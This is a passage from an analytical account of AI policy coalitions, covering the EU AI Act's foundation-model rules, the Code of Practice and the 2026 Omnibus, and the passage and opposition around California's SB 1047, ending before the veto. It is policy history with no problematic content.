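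The brief was the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended in 2021. The eight people who wrote it had "deeper concerns" about the Act, such as how much it left to standard-setting bodies, but set them aside to answer a few questions about general-purpose models. Unlike the pause letter, the brief contained no account of superhuman machines for an AI ethics scholar to object to. Catastrophic-risk researchers had to accept examples about hate speech, privacy and facial recognition, but these were easier to accept because hardly anyone in that camp denies those harms.

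Nobody from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is on the brief's list of signatories. FLI and the AI Now Institute were pressing for much the same change, but the evidence that FLI coordinated directly with the rights groups comes from the two 2022 texts.

In a letter later that April, 12 MEPs called for rules aimed specifically at powerful general-purpose AI and for international cooperation on AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). The letter came soon after the experts' call, though ChatGPT had already made the subject hard for legislators to ignore. In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, Hosuk Lee-Makiyama and Claudia Lozano of the trade think tank ECIPE call ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment" for European capitals and think the whole law might have failed without it.

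### Parliament's rules, and the argument over tiers

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, with a new Article 28b that set out the details the Council had postponed. Developers of foundation models would have to show that they had done what they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, checked their training data for bias and limited the environmental damage from their data centres. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* sums these up as a duty of due diligence.

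Supporters of regulation welcomed this, but they held two different views of which models mattered. The April signatories wanted the law to reach well beyond the largest models, to include statistical models that could predict patients' health risks or allocate welfare benefits, because even a modest model can seriously harm the people it is used to assess. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a rights organisation that signed the brief, based its case on the number of people such systems affect, the opacity of the supply chain and the unequal power of the companies in it.

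Someone who mainly fears catastrophe has less reason to worry about a welfare model, and may prefer that regulators spend their limited time on the few systems that could help build a weapon. Dreksler and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the April brief and then helped write Seger's paper, which dealt only with highly capable models. These positions are compatible, since a person can want light rules for all models and heavier ones for a few. But signatories of the brief had not had to say how heavy the rules for each should be.

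The Future of Life Institute tried to satisfy both concerns. In a position paper of July 2023, Brakel and Uuk asked for Parliament's proposed duties to apply to all general-purpose systems and opposed separate classes. They pointed out that Parliament's definition would cover GPT-4, which other companies built on, but might miss Anthropic's Claude, which they described as available only as a stand-alone product. Developers could then avoid the rules by refusing to let European firms build on their models. This is an argument against sorting models by business strategy, but it doesn't rule out sorting them by capability, which the negotiators turned to next.

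They also asked for requirements beyond those Parliament had offered. Developers would have to check who their business customers were, as banks do, and what those customers used the model for, and an outside body would assess each system. Their reasons included the risks of bias, disinformation, and help with chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise in which the duties attached to a model would grow with its potential impact. Under this tiered approach, smaller European companies would face light rules, governments could tell voters that they had dealt with the most powerful systems, and each group of campaigners would get something. Negotiators could also debate where to draw the line between tiers, which was easier than deciding which harms mattered.

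### The breakdown of November 2023

By autumn the Commission, the Council and Parliament were in trilogue, the closed negotiations that settle the final text. At a technical meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), representatives of several large countries said they no longer wanted the foundation-model rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Parliament's side ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a few days later that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances of passing at 10 per cent at most.

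On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They said that they still wanted a comprehensive law, but that it should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would work as follows:

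- Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails. It might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of studies on bias and the results of security tests.
- An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and anyone who noticed a breach could report it there.
- Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, governments could introduce sanctions after a period of observation and a study of the failures.

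This would have made only the document compulsory. Fortune (2023) explained that an application such as ChatGPT could still be subject to the Act's rules, but its underlying model, GPT-4, would not. The three governments also rejected the Spanish compromise, writing that they opposed "a two-tier approach for foundation models".

An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper from France, Germany and Italy was "a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that the institutions could move the rules out of the law and leave the details for later, but that this was "not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Parliament's negotiators rejected the three governments' plan.

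The Council's voting rules gave France, Germany and Italy great leverage. A law needs the backing of governments that represent 65 per cent of the EU's population, and these three represent nearly half, so they could block the Act with one more government. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that a sufficient majority for rules on foundation models was unlikely. Another meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

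Campaigners each responded in their own terms, much as they had campaigned. According to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the choice between innovation and regulation false. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to protest. The Mozilla Foundation, which had defended open models a month earlier, said it saw a middle ground and warned that the dispute could cause the whole Act to fail.

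### Why France changed its position

France had chaired the Council's negotiations on rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, and all three governments belonged to the Council when it adopted its position that December. Agence Europe called their paper a U-turn. That is fair, but a government that holds the presidency is supposed to broker a deal among the others, so France's work on the rules isn't strong evidence that French ministers wanted them.

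The most common explanation is commercial. Mistral, a French start-up, launched in early 2023 to build foundation models, and Aleph Alpha was building them in Germany with money from SAP and Bosch. Before then, a strict rule would have burdened foreign companies, as the Future of Life Institute had pointed out in 2022 to make the rule more appealing. Afterwards, it would also burden a company that the French government hoped would compete with OpenAI.

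Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, told a conference in New York while in office, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. He then became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In November 2023, Fortune described him as a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron who was leading the company's lobbying. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, along with representatives of Meta and Google. French senators criticised his conflict of interest.

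Soon after Parliament's vote in June 2023, O, Mensch and Mistral's two other founders signed an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* and the other EU institutions. More than 160 people signed, most of them executives of companies such as Siemens, Airbus and Renault. They claimed that Parliament's text would endanger Europe's "technological sovereignty", and asked for a law that stated broad principles and left the rest to a specialist regulator. They accepted that developers should owe a duty of care and test new models for safety.

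It is not established whether O had also signed the pause letter in March. The early list of signatories included false names, and two open letters on AI from that spring and summer are easy to confuse. Even if he did sign, the pause would not have affected Mistral, just as it did not affect Mostaque's Stability AI. Other evidence documents well how his views changed between his time as a minister and his time as a lobbyist.

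Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) gives a different commercial explanation. It attributes the governments' turnaround to the American companies, whose chief executives had travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state. By its count, 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. That is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show who persuaded the French government, and *Fortune* thought it more likely that France and Germany had their own firms in mind.

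The other explanation is that ministers believed what they wrote. In *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Reuters, carried by the Inquirer, 2023), Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe must regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to "play in the top AI league". The same principle was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, before Mistral existed. The worry about sovereignty also predates the company. In the summer of 2022 the French entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who feared that Europe would miss AI as it had missed the internet, proposed a non-profit laboratory with state backing, according to Fortune (2025). He and his partners dropped the non-profit idea, and he became one of Mistral's advisers and main shareholders.

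The governments' opposition to tiers is the best test of these explanations, because a rule for the largest models alone would have spared Mistral and burdened its American rivals. A government that only wanted to limit a start-up's costs that year should have welcomed it. The Decoder reported that the three governments feared customers would trust smaller European developers less if strict rules covered only the big ones. Mistral also hoped to become big, so a rule that looked lenient in 2023 would have worked against it if it succeeded.

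Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The overlap weakens the sovereignty argument as an explanation of the company's motives, but it is little evidence about those of ministers.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano think EU industrial planners had always hoped that regulation would slow AI down while Europe caught up. They treat this motive as well known and don't document it, but a similar belief would explain the French reversal. A government that consistently wanted a strong European industry could support rules on foundation models when every developer was foreign and oppose them once one was French. Commercial interest best explains why the reversal came in 2023, and beliefs about sovereignty explain why the governments were so receptive to two small companies.

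None of this broke the alliance of campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, the rights groups and the AI Now Institute had asked for binding duties on developers, and France, Germany and Italy were never their partners. The three governments abandoned a position they had shared with other governments, much as officials in the offshore oil study had done.

### The deal of December 2023

The last trilogue began on 6 December and lasted three days. According to IAPP, the hardest disputes by the closing hours were about police use of AI and an exemption for national security, where France wanted broad freedom. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

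They kept binding rules for foundation models, and they kept the tiers. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, describe the result as a separate track for general-purpose models beside the Act's older classification by use. It has three parts:

- **All general-purpose models.** Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.
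- **Models with systemic risk.** The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.
- **Open models.** Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and information on its use under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties. They must still obey the copyright rule and publish the training summary. The exemption disappears if the model poses systemic risk.

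Chun and colleagues cite a report that the 10^25 threshold was a compromise between Parliament and the Commission, one of which wanted 10^24 and the other 10^26. Those figures differ by a factor of a hundred in computation, so the choice decided whether the extra duties would soon reach many companies or only a handful. Yet the negotiators settled it in a few days, while the question of whether the law should have any such rules had nearly ended the talks. This fits the ACF's prediction that coalitions compromise more readily on secondary beliefs than on core ones.

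Mistral and the French government also won concessions. Macron had openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, as Chun and colleagues note, and the law included one. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but the duties for ordinary models were close to an expanded model card, and a code of practice would fill in the details.

The final Act suited campaigners worried about the most capable systems better than those worried about models used in welfare. It covered developers, as they had all asked, and a new AI Office within the Commission would enforce the rules, as Brakel and Uuk had wanted. But it didn't require outside assessment of each system or checks on customers. Only developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations had to test them and reduce their dangers. For models below that threshold, the Act dropped Parliament's proposed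 duty to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and developers mostly had to disclose information.

### The Code of Practice

The Act required developers of the largest models to address "systemic risks" without fully defining them. Independent experts worked with the AI Office and more than a thousand participants to draft a code of practice that was supposed to specify these risks. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they are complying with the law.

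The third draft of the code of practice, from March 2025, required every developer to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It moved large-scale discrimination to a second list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Fortune (2025) reported that month that a group of MEPs had written to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, to object. They said that the Act required tests for discrimination and disinformation, and that the draft wrongly presented them as "entirely voluntary".

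In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the Future of Life Institute had treated bias and safety as two reasons for one rule. Once the rule existed, someone had to decide whether developers must test a model for bias as thoroughly as for its ability to help with a weapon. There is a case for the drafters' ranking, because a handful of very large models may add to the danger of a biological attack, whereas bias arises in models of every size and the Act separately regulates high-risk uses such as hiring. The MEPs could answer that bias in a model used by hundreds of products affects a whole society at once, which is what the April 2023 signatories had meant by "systemic" risks.

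The evidence points more to pressure from companies and governments than to a fight among former allies. The MEPs suspected that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration, which had attacked the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reported that Meta had condemned the previous draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process.

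A company that wants fewer duties will naturally object first to the ones that are hardest to measure, and bias is harder to test for than the ability to write malware. So companies could weaken the part of the code of practice that mattered most to rights groups without any catastrophic-risk group asking them to. The two camps' priorities had diverged, but neither camp publicly opposed the other's aim, so this was not a break by the standard used for the other episodes.

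In early July 2025, 46 executives asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the duties for general-purpose models, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Their companies included Airbus, Lufthansa, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, whose position had hardly changed since 2023. The Commission refused, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*, and published the final code later that month. The code kept the same four compulsory risks, though developers were to consider threats to fundamental rights when they looked for others.

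### The Omnibus and the start of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, the older core of the Act, were due to apply a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the law in a package called the AI Omnibus.

Fundamental-rights and consumer groups objected in an *Open Letter* that Amnesty International published in 2026 as the trilogue approached. They said the Commission had gone far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make and had not followed basic democratic procedures.

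The talks stalled that spring. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* describes a meeting that failed at about two in the morning. The negotiators had agreed on the new timetable but not on how to regulate AI inside products such as medical devices and toys. Parliament wanted to leave more of these products to the laws that already govern them, and the Council resisted. Parliament had been the stricter of the two in 2023, but voters elected a new one in 2024. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared for the rules faced chaos.

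The institutions reached a deal. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). On 2 August 2026, as the Act had originally scheduled, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

The rules are taking effect in the opposite order to the one the Commission planned in 2021. Models that its proposal barely mentioned came under enforceable rules first, and the protections against biased hiring tools, which were in the text from the beginning, will take effect last. A rights group that joined the campaign for foundation-model rules in 2022 to strengthen those protections has so far received the model rules but not the protections.

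## California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill dealt almost entirely with catastrophes, whereas campaigners in Brussels had asked for one law to deal with both biased and dangerous models. Some of the best-known companies and politicians that had spoken in favour of regulating AI opposed the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

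### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined "covered models" as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. The EU's computing threshold for systemic risk was ten times lower. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that a covered model would need roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing model.

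Developers had to guard against four kinds of "critical harm":

- Somebody makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
- A model carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for one, and causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
- A model acting with little human oversight causes harm on the same scale, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.
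- Some other harm of comparable severity occurs.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, a rule close to the marginal-risk argument about open weights.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the company would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The company had to publish the protocol, though it could black out trade secrets and dangerous details. Before releasing the model, it had to assess the danger, keep the test results and take reasonable care to add safeguards, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also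 have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. A developer could be fined for unsafe development only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. A court could also award damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

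The bill would also have protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more people the computing power to do AI research.

### Three sponsors and their reasons

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group that had published the extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the public to share in the benefits of AI.

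The Action Fund told the Assembly committee that inaction could endanger Californians and seriously harm national security. In a California State Senate press release, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, described the bill as a way to hold large technology companies to account for their "unchecked power". Her organisation came up with CalCompute, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author had heard that somebody made a deal to combine that proposal with what the safety groups wanted. He favoured the bill and relied mainly on anonymous sources among its backers.

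The alliance among SB 1047's three sponsors may have been partly an incompletely theorized agreement, since each could support safety tests for its own reasons. It may also have been partly a trade, since the bill included CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would do little to prevent a biological attack. The final text made CalCompute depend on a later appropriation, so the group that had proposed it was campaigning for a bill that might never produce the cluster.

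By June the bill's registered supporters included several AI safety organisations, such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, as well as the California council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. The Future Society, which had signed a letter with European rights groups in 2022, also supported it.

Elon Musk and his company xAI later endorsed the bill. Astral Codex Ten gives much of the credit to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also a safety adviser to xAI. Opponents had called Hendrycks's investments a conflict of interest, and he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company. Musk's support was consistent with his signature on the pause letter. Rules on OpenAI also suited him, but xAI would have had to follow the same rules if it trained a covered model.

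SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television actors, was mainly worried that AI would copy its members' voices and take their work, and the bill would have prevented neither. The policy writer Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, complained that some of the hundred or more actors Encode Justice recruited dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe. If he is right, those actors supported the bill without accepting its premise, which made them unreliable partners for the next bill.

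### The August amendments

Wiener changed the bill several times. The largest changes came in August, when it passed through the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills that cost the state money. The June version and the final version differ in these ways:

| Subject | June version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
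| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | An existing state agency and a nine-member board |
| Yearly report by a senior officer | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |
| Recipient of the protocol | The new division | The public, in redacted form, and the Attorney General |
| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Independent audit every year, from 2026 |
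| Basis for fines | Cost of developing the model, except labour | Cost of the computing used in training |
| Fine-tuned model that counts as a new model | 3×10^25 operations or more | 3×10^25 operations or more, at a cost above $10 million |
| Uniform public prices for access to models | Required | Dropped |

Most of these changes loosened the bill, though the earlier audits and the published protocols made it stricter. The Senate had already passed one version by 32 votes to 1. Riker's size principle implies that Wiener should have stopped making concessions with a majority that large, but he also needed the governor's signature, and opposition was growing. The Senate approved the softer final version by only 29 votes to 9.

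Many of the August changes matched requests from Anthropic. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written but would if Wiener made all the changes Anthropic proposed. It accepted what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that companies should have safety plans, tell the truth about them and have an incentive to make them work. It objected to the state enforcing standards for those plans before any harm had occurred.

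Anthropic based this objection on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities in it the first time they applied it to a product. If a company could not get its own plan right, Anthropic reasoned, a new state agency with no experience building such models might well make bad rules and lock them in. It proposed letting companies write their own plans and holding them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

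Anthropic argued that AI developers should investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it, because they can train a model to refuse to help. It contrasted them with laptop manufacturers, whom a court would not blame if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack.

Liability works best when the company survives the accident and can pay for the damage, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer is worth. The people who most feared AI therefore had the least reason to rely on lawsuits. The final bill kept elements of both prevention and liability. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was harmed, but could seek fines only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

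On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It described the bill as halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It still objected to the short deadline for reporting incidents, the customer checks and whistleblower protections it thought people could abuse. Anthropic listed the bill's advantages and disadvantages but did not ask Newsom to sign it.

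Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, which is fair, though the support was guarded. Nearly everything Anthropic had wanted to change concerned penalties, deadlines and agencies, which are secondary matters in the ACF's sense. Anthropic agreed with the sponsors that catastrophic risks were serious and that companies would not manage them well without outside pressure. It also stood to gain, because the amended bill would mostly have made competitors adopt the kind of plan it had already written.

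### Whether the risk was real

Some opponents thought the bill addressed an imaginary problem. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, accused legislators of hampering the state's leading industry over a "theoretical scenario" (*SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, by the Chamber of Progress). Investors called the risks science fiction.

In a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the Assembly, two Democratic members of Congress from California, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024), made a more careful argument. They did not deny that AI could be dangerous, but wrote that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the tests and standards developers would need in order to comply were badly underdeveloped. They thought the bill put speculative misuse ahead of demonstrable harms such as scams and fake pornography. They preferred to guard against biological or nuclear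 weapons through federal controls on the physical materials and equipment an attacker needs.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had answered the first kind of criticism on 7 August in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They wrote that the timing and nature of the risks were uncertain, but that the risks were probable and significant enough to justify safety tests. They added that if the dangers were really science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them.

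That last argument is only partly right. A company that doubts a catastrophe will happen should not worry much about liability for one, but it must still pay auditors, run tests and write reports, and it may delay a useful product. The argument also doesn't address Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint that standards were immature. Anthropic agreed with them that the science was young, and concluded that the state should require safety plans without prescribing their contents. The August version of the bill moved much closer to that position.

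Controls on laboratory equipment would also do nothing about cyberattacks or damage that a model caused without instructions from anyone, which were two of the four harms in the bill.

### Who should regulate

Other opponents, most clearly OpenAI, accepted that advanced AI should be regulated but thought California should not do it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to withdraw licences. SB 1047 was much milder, since it required no licences and relied on companies to assess their own models.

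On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE". The company argued that biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the relevant experts, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in competition with China. It saw a role for states in regulating deepfakes and bias in hiring, and in helping to build data centres.

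Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true, since its letter mentions the safety protocols and the new board only to say that such work belongs in Washington. But a company that thinks states should not regulate a field has no need to discuss the details of a state bill.

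The backers' stronger reply was that Congress was unlikely to act. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener said he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. Bengio and his colleagues pointed out that a recent Supreme Court decision had also weakened federal agencies. Anthropic agreed that the issue might in theory be better handled at the federal level, but feared that Congress would not act in time. The bill also provided that it would not apply where federal law preempted it.

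The federal bills that OpenAI said it supported would give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, widen researchers' access to computing and fund AI education. None of them, as OpenAI described them, included licensing. Altman had asked for federal licensing when no such law was in sight, and 15 months later his company opposed a weaker state law, arguing that Washington should act first. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company for this in their own letter.

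Altman, Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all signed the 22-word extinction statement. When the organisation behind it asked for a law, the three scientists supported the bill, but Altman's company, OpenAI, did not. OpenAI had never joined the alliance behind the bill, so this was a disagreement over what should follow the statement, not a defection.

The opposition of Democratic members of Congress is harder to explain, because Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy laws and clean-air rules against federal preemption. Both had also helped to write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. They now argued that states should defer to Congress on this subject. On 15 August they and six other Californian Democrats, including Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom. According to OpenAI's letter, they took the rare step of encouraging him to veto the bill if the Assembly passed it in its current form.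 Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed it.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that Pelosi was protecting donors, her own investments or her daughter's chances against Wiener in a future election. It offers no proof, and people in policy fights tend to suspect their opponents of bad motives, a pattern known as the devil shift. Lofgren and Eshoo explained their reasons in detail and praised parts of the bill, including CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. They seem to have sincerely believed that the bill was premature, though their position also suited companies in their state.

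### Who would pay

The California Chamber of Commerce led a large group of trade associations against the bill, including those for land-title companies and petrol retailers, whose members were unlikely to train a covered model. In June the chamber objected to vague duties, harsh penalties and the risk that developers would be held responsible for uses they could not foresee, but it acknowledged that recent amendments had taken important steps for open-source developers. By late August, amendments had addressed some of its complaints, such as the threat of criminal penalties for perjury, but the chamber still held in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill.

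The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his goal was laudable but that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead. Others warned that start-ups would leave the state. Bengio and his colleagues called this claim false because the bill affected only models that cost more than $100 million to train and applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office to Texas. Wiener also cited the cost threshold. Their answer is convincing for companies too small to train such models.

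Lofgren and Eshoo feared that if only a few large firms had to comply with SB 1047, they would gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect themselves. Chamber of Progress predicted that the bill would entrench the existing leaders, and other critics called it a plot by large companies to shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten replied that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Their opposition is good evidence against a plot, although a rule can help large companies even if they did not ask for it.

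Google's position is less well documented than OpenAI's. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta both expressed concerns in letters to Wiener, and that Meta warned the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, like Altman, had signed the extinction statement.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would all have had similar duties under the bill, so cost alone does not explain why they disagreed about it. The first three already had voluntary safety frameworks that resembled the bill's protocols. For them, the main new burdens would have been audits, lawsuits and losing the freedom to change their plans quietly. Anthropic was willing to accept these if its competitors had to as well.

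### Developers who publish their weights

Open-source developers had a separate complaint about what other people might do with their models. Early versions of the bill required a "full shutdown" capability, and many developers feared having to build a shutdown switch into models that anyone could download and copy. Nobody can recall such copies, so the duty would in effect have banned open release.

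The sponsors and their allies said this was no longer true, if it ever had been. The Assembly committee wrote in June that open-source developers could "rest easy" because downloaded models would contain no kill switch. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li nevertheless argued in *Fortune* that the kill switch would devastate open-source AI, and Pelosi and other members of Congress cited her. An article that Astral Codex Ten quotes called Li's claim false and noted that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. The bill's backers were right about the final text, which required a shutdown capability only for models and copies that the developer controlled.

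The fear of liability was better founded. The bill required developers to test for the dangers of later modifications, including fine-tuning by others, and to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk. Responsibility passed to whoever modified the model only if they used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

The Assembly committee, which favoured the bill, doubted that anyone could meet its requirements. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. On these figures, someone could change a model using one 65-millionth as much data as its original training, while the developer remained responsible for changes that used up to nearly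 a third of the original computing power. The committee's solution was to let a state agency adjust the thresholds from 2027.

The final text made the matter more confusing. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning stayed within 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that left out the cheap modifications that worried both sides. But the bill still required developers to assess the dangers of all later modifications, so a cautious lawyer would have told the developer of a very large open model to prepare for cheap fine-tuning.

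Catastrophic-risk groups saw this as the purpose of the rule, because users can remove the safeguards from an open model. Open-science advocates argued that the rule punished developers for other people's crimes and gave companies a reason to keep their models closed. Lofgren and Eshoo, who cited Mozilla's statement on openness, added that a California restriction would not stop developers in other states from publishing models that Californians could download.

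Two limits in the bill reduced the legal risk to open developers. It required only reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety, and it did not hold developers responsible for harm to which their model had not materially contributed. No existing open model came near the threshold, so the dispute was mostly about whether anyone should be able to publish much larger models later, a question the NTIA had put off in July.

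### Why AI ethics groups held back

Neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute appears on the committee's June lists of supporters and opponents. Two civil liberties and privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, registered as willing to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Such organisations had given the campaign in Brussels stronger support.

Much of the coolness toward the bill stemmed from its text. If a hiring tool had rejected thousands of qualified people because of their race, that would not have counted as a critical harm, and a welfare system that wrongly cut off payments would probably have cost too little to build to count as a covered model. The bill reserved seats on its nine-member board for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and for the industry and open-source developers, but none for civil-rights or labour groups. The consortium that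 was to plan CalCompute was the only body on which the bill reserved places for unions and allowed for ethicists.

The bill's opponents also drew on the work of AI ethics scholars. Lofgren and Eshoo, who asked for a targeted approach to "real-world harm", cited Emily Bender's testimony to Congress as contradicting the bill's assumptions, along with a paper Deborah Raji had co-written on disagreements within AI safety. OpenAI, too, suggested that states should work on bias and deepfakes. Scholars who had spent years asking for such laws could hardly welcome their use as an argument against regulating OpenAI, but they had little reason to fight for SB 1047 either.

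Some on the left did come round. *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, described the contest as one of "capitalism versus humanity". Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, wrote that he had once dismissed much of the talk about AI's power as hype but changed his mind after using it. Astral Codex Ten attributed the shift partly to people worried about catastrophe finally fighting the large technology companies in public, after critics had for years accused them of serving those companies. Fighting a common opponent in public may have built more trust between the camps than any discussion of their differences, although two magazines are a small sample.

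### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, with 48 votes according to FastDemocracy or 49 according to Astral Codex Ten. The Senate passed it the next day. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly.

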